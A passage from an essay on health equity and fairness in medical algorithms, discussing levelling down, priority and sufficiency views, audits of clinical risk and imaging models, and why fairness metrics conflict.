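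Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers often level down without meaning to. A parity metric is a fairness test that requires some statistic, such as the false negative rate, to be equal across groups. It does not specify the shared value, so two groups pass whether their rates are both 10% or both 90%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that passes. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these. Developers therefore lose the least accuracy by raising some uncertain predictions in the group the model serves badly and lowering some in the group it serves well. Raising the first group to the second group's original level would require changing more certain predictions, which would reduce accuracy further.

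Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example is a lung cancer model that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can reclassify as "high risk" the Black patients whose "low risk" rating is most doubtful. This causes more false alarms, but an unnecessary scan does much less harm than a missed cancer. Eventually, further reclassification would cause too many false alarms, even though a gap between the groups remains. The developers can then stop, or they can close the gap by missing more cancers in white patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues defend reclassifying Black patients but object to deliberately making the model worse for white patients.

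Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran tutorial code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on public datasets about income and credit. In the results they present, the code reached parity by improving the chosen statistic for one sex and worsening it for the other. These results suggest levelling down but don't establish it, and the data are not medical. A loss for one group counts as levelling down only if the other group's gain did not depend on it, and they concede that the results leave this open. It is hard to find out because developers usually report the size of the gap without showing whose results went up or down. They cite stronger evidence from Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed gaps by finding fewer true cases, on average, in every group.

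Levelling down is sometimes defensible. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept it where an entrenched advantage blocks fair access to something scarce, for example when a college cannot afford to fund women's athletics at the level it has long given men's. They also accept it as a temporary protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences to hasten marriage rights for same-sex couples. Neither justification applies to cancer detection, because finding a white patient's tumour takes nothing away from a Black patient.

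Places in a prevention programme can be scarce, however. If the diabetes clinic has only 400 places and moves 50 of them to the poor district, some people lose and others gain, so this is redistribution rather than levelling down. Read literally, the 2017 report's ban would forbid this too. That seems too strict, because any transfer of a scarce treatment worsens somebody's prospects.

### Priority, sufficiency and mixed views

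Parfit's alternative to equality is the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe but would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down. Likewise, helping a badly off person matters more because of that person's own condition, whether or not anyone else is better off.

The Priority View gives the clinic no reason to change the 20 scores, since nobody badly off would benefit. It can still favour the poor district in the choice between a repair that finds 30 more cases in the wealthy district and one that finds 25 more in the poor district. If each case found does the same good, it favours the poor district as long as a case there has more than 1.2 times the weight of a case in the wealthy district. Parfit admits that the view does not supply the weight and that people must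 use their judgment. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, rejects equality because of levelling down but also faults priority, because it can favour small benefits for people who are already well off over substantial benefits for others.

A sufficiency view avoids that result by requiring only that everyone have enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose similar requirements for software, which they call minimum rate constraints. The clinic might require its score to find at least 60% of future cases in every district. The wealthy district already meets this minimum, but the poor district is at 40%, so the engineers have to improve the score there and have no reason to make it worse anywhere else.

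*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) observes that a test based on sufficiency can still permit levelling down if it only compares groups. For example, if the same share of each group must have enough, reducing that share in every group could satisfy the test. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, so that levelling down the better-off group cannot satisfy the test.

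A fixed minimum has a different weakness. If finding 60% of cases in both districts is enough, then an upgrade that finds 95% in the wealthy district and changes nothing in the poor one is also acceptable. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* suggests a partial remedy, because the right it describes is to the highest attainable standard of health, which rises as medicine improves. States came to owe their people vaccines once vaccines were effective and affordable, and the minimum would likewise rise if finding 95% of cases became affordable everywhere. The right also has a comparative element, since states must prevent discrimination in health care whatever their budgets.

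Other philosophers value equality alongside other things. Parfit illustrates this pluralist view with numbers for how well off people are. If everyone starts at 100, a moderate egalitarian can welcome a change that leaves half at 100 and raises half to 200, because the gain outweighs the new inequality. The same person can reject a change that raises half to 200 but lowers the other half to 70, even though the average still rises to 135. A hospital applying this view would accept software that helps only wealthy patients if it doesn't harm poor patients, but might reject software that helps wealthy patients and harms poor ones.

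Larry Temkin, a philosopher whom Parfit quotes, accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are, but denies that this is a reason to blind anybody. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the levelling-down objection. One of Temkin's arguments, as Parfit reports it, is that something can be bad without being bad for anyone. Most people would think it bad if the worst murderers fared better than saints, though it need not be bad for any of them. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive. But Parfit (2012) denied that moderate egalitarians escape it merely by agreeing that levelling down is always worse overall, because a theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

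A hospital can learn from this dispute without settling it. Priority, sufficiency and pluralist views all give reasons to help the patients whom the score misses in the poor district, and none of them justifies making the score worse for the wealthy district. The gap between the districts is still a useful warning, but it is a bad target on its own, and anyone who reports it should also report the level in each group.

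### People hidden inside group averages

Murray and colleagues, who wanted the WHO to measure health differences between individuals, objected that comparing social groups hides differences within them. Such comparisons can hide a serious failure in a clinical algorithm. Suppose that 50 of the 150 people in the poor district who will develop diabetes are recent migrants, and that the score misses 45 of them and 45 of the other 100. Engineers then improve the score for long-settled residents only and find 30 more of their cases. The district's false negative rate falls from 60% to 40%, the same as in the wealthy district, but the score still misses 90% of the cases among migrants.

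The moral claim behind the arithmetic is that justice should concern individual people, not averages, because individuals are the ones who fall ill and suffer. Parfit notes that Thomas Nagel took individual lives as the units of distributive justice. Braveman cites Rawls in support of her definition, and he did apply his rule of priority for the worst-off to a representative member of a group. But he meant the rule for the basic structure of society, so it only indirectly supports comparing groups within a single clinic.

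*Health inequalities and social inequalities in health*, a reply to Murray and colleagues in the WHO's *Bulletin*, defended comparisons by social position. The case for comparing groups is stronger for algorithms because, although a prediction can be right or wrong for one patient, a false negative rate exists only for a set of patients, and somebody has to choose the set. Choosing it by social position involves a value judgment about which differences matter, but this does not make the resulting count less accurate, just as a special concern about lung cancer does not distort a count of tumours.

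The objection still shows that comparing the two districts is not enough. An evaluator who divided the poor district by length of residence would have found the migrants. An evaluator could also start from the patients with the largest errors and look for what they have in common, without choosing groups in advance.

### Whose disadvantage counts

Braveman's definition is meant to identify ill health that adds to an existing disadvantage, so it excludes men's shorter lives and affluent white women's higher incidence of breast cancer. It also helps protect funds meant for disadvantaged groups. Braveman describes a meeting about a federally funded US centre on disparities in oral health, where someone suggested extending its work to the unmet dental needs of the middle class. A looser definition would have given the organisers no specific reason to refuse. She adds that other public health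 funds can meet the needs of advantaged groups, and that the most privileged group almost always has the best health.

A critic can answer that the average man's higher income does not help a man who dies at 62, particularly if he was poor. The definition can cover part of his loss, by comparing poor men with rich men, but not the part that comes from being a man, even if the causes include dangerous jobs or a reluctance to see doctors, which policy could plausibly change. Under the same definition, a depression questionnaire that missed twice as many men as women would be flawed but not inequitable. The exclusion is principled as a rule for spending money set aside for disparities, but much less convincing as an account of whose early deaths matter.

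Somebody also has to decide which groups are disadvantaged. Braveman relies on what researchers know about a society's history, which works for groups with a recognised history. But algorithms can disadvantage people whom nobody had thought of as a group. Heinrichs, in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, describes NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system that was originally a law enforcement tool. It predicted misuse from signs such as visiting several doctors and pharmacies, travelling a long way or paying in cash. Doctors then began to consult it before prescribing pain medication. Its use denied adequate care to people who lived far from specialists, needed several of them, or could not afford insurance or a credit card. Braveman's open list can include rural, disabled and poor patients, but an evaluator who compared patients only by race and sex could easily have missed the problem.

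People also belong to several groups at once. A wealthy Black patient, for example, is disadvantaged by race but advantaged by income. The definition compares groups along one hierarchy at a time and has no rule for combining the results. Comparing subgroups defined by several categories helps, but these subgroups soon become small. The clinic's 2,000 patients include 250 who will develop diabetes. Dividing the patients by district, sex and four ethnic groups produces 16 subgroups with an average of about 16 future cases each, so two or three more or fewer missed cases would change a subgroup's false negative rate considerably. Pooling data from several years or clinics can help, but the smallest subgroups may never have enough data to establish that a gap is systematic.

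### Calling a gap unjust before knowing its cause

Braveman's definition does not require its users to decide whether each difference is unfair, so officials who would rather do nothing cannot delay a programme by demanding proof of injustice first. A critic may reply that this assumes what needs proving. If the word "inequitable" carries moral blame, people who use it ought to show that somebody has been wronged. Murray and colleagues similarly complained that the usual comparisons prejudge causes.

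Braveman's account seems to treat one health disparity as both unjust and impossible to judge. She describes health disparities in general as particularly unjust because they add to existing disadvantage. But one of her main examples is the racial gap in low birth weight, which she concedes nobody can call unfair in itself.

One reply separates how a gap arose from what people do once they know about it. Deontic egalitarians, as Parfit describes them, hold that injustice involves wrongdoing, so a gap that nobody can do anything about is not unjust. On this view, a gap with an innocent cause would not be unjust at first, but leaving it in place could be, if somebody could plausibly reduce it and the people it harms already have less. This defends the standard without requiring a known cause. However, it limits the charge of injustice to those who could have acted, and the charge weakens if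 acting would be very burdensome or would harm others. A telic egalitarian could call the gap bad whatever its cause, but would then have to answer the levelling-down objection.

The choice of remedy still depends on the cause. Heinrichs imagines an algorithm for post-traumatic stress disorder, which takes different forms in women and men. Part of the difference is physiological, and part arises because gender affects how often people are exposed to trauma. Researchers classifying the disorder would want to remove the effect of unequal exposure from their data. Doctors using the algorithm for diagnosis might need to keep it, because exposure is a risk factor for their patients even if its origin is unjust. Making the two groups' predictions equal could leave ill people undiagnosed.

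A disparity of unknown cause is a good reason to investigate and to make a repair if a safe one exists, but a much weaker reason to blame a developer or to withdraw software that helps patients in every group.

### Health and other goods

Even a well-founded complaint of inequity can conflict with other things people value. Braveman writes that health equity should not displace all other concerns, and the philosophers she draws on would agree. Sen, for example, values capability, which includes freedom as well as health.

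Kidney transplantation in the United States is a real case in which equity conflicted with total benefit. Heinrichs takes the example from a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The original policy aimed to gain as many years of healthy life as possible from each donated organ. Transplants last longer when the tissues of donor and recipient match, good matches are less common between people of different ethnic groups, and most donors were white. Patients of colour therefore received fewer transplants. A reformed policy gave less weight to matching, which shifted some organs to patients of colour but reduced the total benefit.

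Liberty can also conflict with equity. Parfit mentions Robert Nozick's view that most goods are not available for anyone to distribute, because particular people are already entitled to them. Few people would apply this view to places in a publicly funded prevention programme, but it is a stronger objection to a scheme that took private resources or pressed patients to take part. If residents of the poor district declined the programme more often, for reasons of their own, achieving equal outcomes might require pressuring them, whereas providing equal opportunity would not. Braveman's later definition handles this case better than one that mentions only outcomes, because it emphasises opportunity.

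Giving priority to individual need can favour people outside the disadvantaged group. Parfit imagines a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness that occasionally affects the rich and subsidising seaside holidays for the same number of poor people. He stipulates that everyone concerned would prefer the holiday to that amount of relief. Someone who would still relieve the pain first gives priority to urgent needs, even when the people who have them are better off overall. Parfit does not find this view absurd, and emergency departments follow much the same principle when they treat patients by urgency rather than income.

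For such conflicts, Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed four procedural conditions for fair decisions about limits on care. Institutions must publish their decisions and reasons. The reasons must appeal to evidence and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant to meeting a population's needs within a budget. Anyone affected must be able to challenge a decision, and the institution must be able to revise it. Someone must ensure that the first three conditions are met. Heinrichs reports Alex Friedman's objection that reasonable people disagree about whether some reasons, such as a patient's age, are relevant, and about how much weight to give the reasons they share.

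Heinrichs adds that a policy can have unwanted effects even when everyone accepts the reasons for it. Few people would object to placing kidneys where they last longest, and the policy did not mention race. Its effect on patients of colour became clear only when someone compared the groups. Heinrichs concludes that fair procedures require measuring how their principles affect different groups, and that algorithms can help with this. Such measurement makes the equity standard useful even where decision-makers give equity only moderate weight, because they need to know how each policy affects each group before they can decide how much equity to trade for longer-lasting transplants.

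### Is priority by group a form of discrimination?

The kidney example also bears on the common political complaint that favouring disadvantaged groups is itself discriminatory. Braveman reports that opponents of affirmative action in the United States, including some vocal members of under-represented groups, call it "reverse discrimination" against men and people of European descent. A similar argument applies to medicine. If being Black is no reason to give a patient worse care, neither is being white. A poor white patient who loses a place to a richer Black patient at the same risk has done nothing to deserve it and may well have had the harder life.

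Much of what the standard requires of developers involves no such preference. When the clinic compares its false negative rates by district, it is checking the score for errors. If it corrects the score, people in the poor district receive more places because their risk is higher than the old score indicated, and a wealthy patient at the same risk also receives a place.

A hospital also cannot avoid favouring a group by leaving group membership out of its rules. Neither kidney policy used ethnicity to decide individual cases, yet the choice between them affected who received organs. Mittelstadt and colleagues defend some unequal treatment where equal treatment would entrench an earlier disadvantage. They reject barring men from university courses but accept abolishing an entry requirement that only graduates of all-male schools could meet, although men lose an advantage as a result. Braveman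 goes further, arguing that human rights agreements could help to defend affirmative action in the United States where the disparities it addresses affect health.

The complaint is still largely valid where a hospital would use group membership itself to choose between patients with equal needs. History can explain why a group has less on average, but the two patients may not fit that average. The Priority View suggests considering each patient's own circumstances, such as income and housing. This would help many of the same people without ranking anyone by race, but it would overlook disadvantages that Black patients face at every level of income. Legality aside, people who think those disadvantages are large will accept some use of race as a stand-in for them, unless they think institutions should never rank people by race.

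### What a test of software leaves out

Critics on the other side worry that testing algorithms for equity is too weak a requirement. Sreya (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in public health*, points out that much of medical AI predicts risks for individuals. Concentrating on personal risk may divert attention and money from housing, education, working conditions and pollution. Sreya sees more value in software that reveals risks people share, such as models that forecast dengue outbreaks.

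The clinic's figures cover 1,000 patients from each district, all of whom had already reached the clinic. They leave out people who could not get an appointment, could not pay or did not trust doctors, and so will the records that developers use to train the next model. The score could work equally well for every patient in the table while the people with the greatest needs never reached the clinic. Comparing error rates would not reveal this. Nor would it assess the choice to build a diabetes score instead of, for example, a system for finding families in damp housing, or show who had a part in that choice.

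Equal results can also leave people with unequal standing. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them, a decision the US Supreme Court upheld in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access, since neither had any public pools, but the city had shown that it would rather close the pools than let both groups use them together. On the relational view of equality they discuss, inequality is bad when it prevents people from living together as equal citizens, and equal access does not fix that. Medical software raises a milder version of this problem. Replacing a biased doctor with an opaque model may reduce errors for a disadvantaged group but leave its members with nobody who can explain why they were refused treatment.

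These objections apply more to a narrow use of the standard than to the standard itself. Braveman's definition covers housing, working conditions and the allocation of health care, so an evaluator who accepts it has no reason to examine only the software. Unjust institutions also do not justify refusing useful software until they are reformed. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that states should not restrict medical AI unnecessarily and may have to invest in it where it improves care cost-effectively, though not ahead of basics such as safe food and water. In the earlier example, a repaired score and an effective programme prevented 45 cases of diabetes in the poor district, and those people would benefit whatever happened to housing there.

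It is easier to care about several problems at once than to fund them all. Sreya raises the risk of diverting resources but does not measure it, so its size is uncertain. A health authority can still compare the score with other uses of its own budget. If spending the same money on better housing or a reliable bus to the clinic would prevent more diabetes in the poor district, the equity standard favours those uses, even if the score is equally accurate for everyone.

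## What audits of medical algorithms found

Researchers use audits to find out whether a particular algorithm leaves a disadvantaged group with worse health or care. An auditor links the algorithm's outputs to the same patients' later health and compares the results across groups. The table for the two diabetes districts is a small, invented audit. Real audits are harder because companies own most of the algorithms that health systems use on a large scale. Outsiders can sometimes measure a gap, but without the training data and the prediction target they can only guess at its cause.

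### A care programme that ran on predicted costs

In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published probably the best-known audit of a medical algorithm, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They examined commercial software that US health systems and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

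The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the software scored every patient from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically referred patients above the 97th percentile of risk to the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

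Unlike most auditors, Obermeyer and colleagues could see the software's inputs, its outputs and what it was trained to predict, and they could link each score to the patient's health records. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse control of diabetes, and more severe anaemia and kidney failure.

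The cause was the prediction target. The makers had trained the software to predict each patient's total medical spending, and its scores were well calibrated for spending in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Cost was a poor measure of illness, however, especially for Black patients. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including difficulty with transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. As a result, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to have the same costs and so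 receive the same score.

### What 46.5% and 84% measure

According to the paper's results section, Black patients made up 17.7% of everyone whom the software automatically put forward at the 97th percentile, and 46.5% in a simulation. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No hospital enrolled patients this way. The abstract describes these figures as the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help, which is easy to misread as the share of Black patients who get into the programme.

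The 84% figure comes from different data, the manufacturer's own records of 3.7 million commercially insured patients. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on these records and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company to retrain the software to predict an index that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That percentage does not measure how many more Black patients got help or whether anybody's health improved.

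A further experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve by changing what its algorithm predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome they predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
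|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group to 26.7%, still far below the simulated 46.5%. The model that predicted conditions also identified fewer of the most expensive patients. A hospital that runs the programme partly to save money might prefer to predict avoidable costs, which may be a better guide to savings than total costs because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies.

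### Unjust, or aimed at the wrong target?

The case suits the equity standard because the software worked as designed. It would have passed a check of its cost predictions by race and a check that race was not an input. Yet a hospital that followed the scores would favour white patients over equally ill Black patients. This pattern meets Braveman's definition because it appeared across the range of scores, affected an already disadvantaged group, and was plausibly avoidable, as the retrained models showed.

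A sceptic can reply that choosing a better target is a technical repair. Obermeyer and colleagues call label biases "fixable", and the solution they developed with the manufacturer kept the same patients, inputs and training process. The original score underestimated how ill Black patients were. A hospital that only wanted to send its nurses to the sickest people would have made the same change, without any theory of justice.

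The sceptic is right about the repair, but the usual measures of overall accuracy did little to reveal the problem, since all three models in the experiment predicted one another's targets reasonably well. The repair also does not change the $1,801 difference in spending, which reflects care that Black patients did not receive and would exist without the software.

Engineers can automate part of the search for a bad target. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) returned to the cost problem with a method that estimates how hard it is for a model to learn the patterns in each group's data. They needed only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records. High-risk Black and white patients differed clearly on this measure when high risk was defined by total cost, but the method detected no difference when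 it was defined by chronic conditions. A developer could use such a test to reject a target before training the full model, but people still have to propose alternative targets and decide which groups to compare.

Targets other than cost can also cause label bias. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues discuss the Framingham Risk Score, an early heart-risk calculator that predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure. Black people had higher rates of heart failure than other groups, so a doctor who treated the score as a measure of general cardiovascular risk could underestimate their risk. Later calculators added heart failure and stroke.

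A harder case is a lung cancer model that predicts how many years of life a patient would gain from screening. Black Americans have shorter lives on average, partly because of income and where they live. Coots and colleagues report the concern that such a model may partly predict those conditions instead of the benefit of the scan. If so, a patient could receive a lower priority for screening because poverty was likely to shorten their life. Unlike medical bills, though, years of life gained are a goal of screening. Replacing them as the target would therefore involve a value judgement as well as a correction.

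### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Researchers have also tested whether diagnostic software misses disease more often in some groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained image-recognition models on each of three large public collections of X-rays, from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Bethesda, and on all three combined (707,626 images). They measured how often each model returned "no finding" for patients who had a disease. Hospitals might use such software to decide whom a doctor sees first, and patients wrongly labeled healthy would go to the back of the queue.

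In the Boston data, the models missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The miss rate was often even higher for patients in two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. The same groups generally had fewer false alarms. Random error would have increased both kinds of mistake, so the models seem to have tended to wrongly label these patients healthy.

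The pattern did not hold in the Bethesda data, where the models missed disease most often in men and in people over 80. Those data came from a National Institutes of Health hospital that admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying, and the test set included very few healthy X-rays from the oldest group. The pattern also depended on the choice of statistic. A "no finding" result was more often correct for women than for men, and for younger people than for older ones, because fewer of them were ill. The audit is good evidence that such models can underdiagnose disadvantaged groups, but it does not establish that they always do.

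The problem persists in newer models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited CheXzero in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. The model learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, so it needs no separate diagnostic labels and might in principle have avoided some of the bias in human labelling. They tested it on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and compared it with three radiologists on two of them.

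On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as the radiologists or better. However, the share of cases missed varied more between groups for the model than for the radiologists, whether patients were grouped by sex, age or race, and the gap was especially large between white men and Black women. In the Boston data, CheXzero also missed disease more often in women, in Black patients and in people aged 18 to 40. In the Spanish data, its miss rates for women and men differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

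The comparison with radiologists is useful because a hospital choosing software needs to know whether it would do better or worse than the present service. But the sample is small. Black patients account for about 5% of the full Stanford collection, so a test set with the same mix would include only about 36 X-rays from Black patients, and fewer from Black patients with any one disease. Yang and colleagues also found that CheXzero's internal representation of an X-ray could be used to predict the patient's race fairly well, while radiologists did little better than guess. They suggest that this may help explain the gaps. The finding is consistent with that explanation, but a model can encode race without using it to make a diagnosis.

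### Small gaps and favourable ones

Developers of risk models sometimes test their own models by race, and some find little difference. They usually report the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.722 for Black patients, 0.726 for white patients and 0.713 for Hispanic patients. The lower figure for Hispanic patients could be due to chance, though a similar gap in a larger dataset was statistically significant.

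*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) found an AUC of 0.71 for Black patients and 0.69 for white patients, a difference well within the margin of error. The total number of events the model predicted also matched the number observed for Black, white, female and male patients alike. By contrast, *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (2025) found a slightly lower AUC for Black patients, 0.82 against 0.85.

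Whether an audit finds bias can also depend on the test it uses. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Lucas and colleagues used data from 112,077 patients to examine four models that predict readmission after bowel cancer surgery. Error rates differed significantly by race in every model, yet the models passed the "four-fifths rule" for Black patients compared with white patients. This rule comes from US employment law and flags a model if one group receives favourable predictions less than four-fifths as often as another. In a sample this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so auditors need to report its size and its likely effect on care.

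Sometimes a model scores clearly better for the disadvantaged group. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which surgical patients in Michigan will still be filling opioid prescriptions months later. Its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients, although fewer than 5% of the patients in the dataset were Black. A second model showed a similar but statistically uncertain gap, 0.71 against 0.59.

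Ladhania and colleagues doubt that this is good news. A model can rank patients more easily when their risks differ widely, and risk varied more among the Black patients. On average, the Black patients also had more pain and lived in more disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and 26% of them had the outcome, compared with 20% of white patients. When the researchers compared each Black patient with the most similar white patient, the AUC for white patients rose to 0.88 and the gap was no longer statistically significant.

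The matching supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. About two-thirds of the gap remained, and a smaller sample makes any gap harder to confirm. Ladhania and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the outcome data may also have contributed. Their warning is still useful for applying the equity standard, because a higher AUC can result from the disadvantages the standard is concerned with.

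*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) audited a model that predicts death within 30 days of entering intensive care. Its AUC was 0.95 for patients under 50 and 0.85 for those aged 80 or older, while across racial groups it ranged only from 0.88 to 0.91. Many of the oldest patients were at high risk, which may have made them harder to rank. The model's average predictions for Black patients were also off by 2.4 percentage points, an error that AUC does not measure.

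### Algorithms that work better for disadvantaged patients

Choosing a different training target can also reduce a disparity that human methods have overlooked. Pierson and colleagues trained their knee X-ray model on patients' reports of pain instead of doctors' gradings. Black patients reported much more pain than others, a gap of 10.6 points on the study's scale. The standard X-ray grade accounted for only 9% of this gap, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to come from physical causes that are visible on an X-ray but missing from the standard grade, rather than from factors outside the knee such as stress.

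The difference matters because doctors are more likely to offer knee surgery to patients with worse grades. In a simulation, using the model's measure of severity instead doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery, from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether surgery would help these patients. The diversity of the training data also mattered. A model trained without Black patients still accounted for more of the gap than the standard grade did, but only about half as much as models trained on mixed samples of the same size.

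Grote and Keeling use this study to argue that it is acceptable for an algorithm to perform better for traditionally disadvantaged groups if doctors' final decisions are fair. They call such algorithms affirmative algorithms. They add that doctors and software should divide the work in the way that produces the best health outcomes, judged by fairness between groups as well as total welfare. For example, a doctor who knows that the model performs worse for white patients could rely more on the standard grade and a physical examination when assessing them.

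The knee model may not need this defence. Pierson and colleagues did not show that it was less accurate for white patients, and it predicted pain better than the standard grade within racial groups. The defence matters more for a model that trades one group's accuracy for another's, but it works only if doctors correct the error. Grote and Keeling themselves cite evidence that gives reason to doubt they will. In an online experiment about criminal justice, people judged Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Another study found that inexperienced clinicians relied too much on software.

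At the hospital in the care-management audit, doctors had some say over who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and Obermeyer and colleagues could not distinguish the difference from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%. Nobody had told the doctors that the scores understated illness in Black patients, so they might do better with a warning. But a hospital that adopts an affirmative algorithm would need to audit its doctors' decisions as well as the software.

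### What audits leave out

Most audits measure how well an algorithm performs or whom it selects, but not its effect on health. Even the care-management audit relied on the hospital's assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra help. It did not follow patients to see whether giving the algorithm a better target improved their health. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, found 467 studies of fairness in medical AI, all using retrospective data. Audits therefore provide much stronger evidence that algorithms can misdirect care than that they have worsened a group's health.

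The records that auditors treat as correct may also be wrong. In the X-ray collections, software extracted most of the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in Black patients, an audit that relies on their reports may understate the gap. The same can happen with hospital records. In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) studied 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US research programme. They found that electronic health records are less reliable for people who delay care or struggle to afford it. An undiagnosed illness may be missing from both the data used to train a model and the data used to test it.

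Auditors can compare only the patient groups identified in their data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used three X-ray collections, but only the one from Boston included race and insurance status, and it lacked both for about 100,000 images from patients who had never been admitted to intensive care. Liu and colleagues found that 56% of fairness studies examined race or ethnicity, 52% sex or gender, and 30% age, followed by socioeconomic status. Religion and sexual orientation appeared in one study each, although Braveman and Gruskin name both in their definition of health equity. Two-thirds of the studies relied entirely on public datasets, so they could examine only what the original collectors had chosen to record.

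Audits cover medicine just as unevenly, and many specialties use algorithms that hardly anyone has audited. Images made up almost a third of the evidence, mainly in cancer, radiology and dermatology, while family medicine, anaesthesiology, rheumatology and several other fields had fewer than five studies each. Liu and colleagues found one fairness study in oral health, although an earlier review had counted about 200 studies of AI in that field by 2020. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (2026) cites a review by Ingraham and colleagues in which only 5 of 84 studies of decision-support tools in surgery reported any equity analysis.

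The studies also used a narrow range of measures. Among those that compared groups, about 80% used performance measures such as accuracy or the share of cases found, and only 3% considered calibration. Yet researchers found the problem with predicted costs through a form of calibration, by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

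## Why equal error rates are not the same as health equity

Most audits of medical algorithms compare error rates between groups, but critics argue that equalizing these rates does not amount to health equity. A model can widen a gap in health even if its error rates are equal, or narrow one even if it performs worse for the disadvantaged group. Equal error rates also conflict with other reasonable tests of fairness whenever a disease is more common in one group.

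### Why the fairness tests conflict

Suppose a disease affects 5% of group A and 10% of group B, and a model makes predictions for 1,000 people in each. The table gives one result for group A and two possible results for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Cases found | 30 | 60 | 60 |
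| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 95 of 950 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 190 of 900 (21%) |
| Positive predictions that are correct | 30 of 125 (24%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 60 of 250 (24%) |

With equal error rates, a positive prediction is correct 24% of the time in group A and 40% of the time in group B, mainly because B has twice as many cases to find. Predictive parity requires this share to be equal in both groups. The model can meet that requirement by flagging more healthy people in group B, which raises the group's false positive rate to 21%, as in the last column. It could also keep the false positive rate at 10% and find only 28 of group B's 100 cases.

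The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. If p is the prevalence of the disease and V is the share of positive predictions that are correct, then for any model:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − false negative rate)

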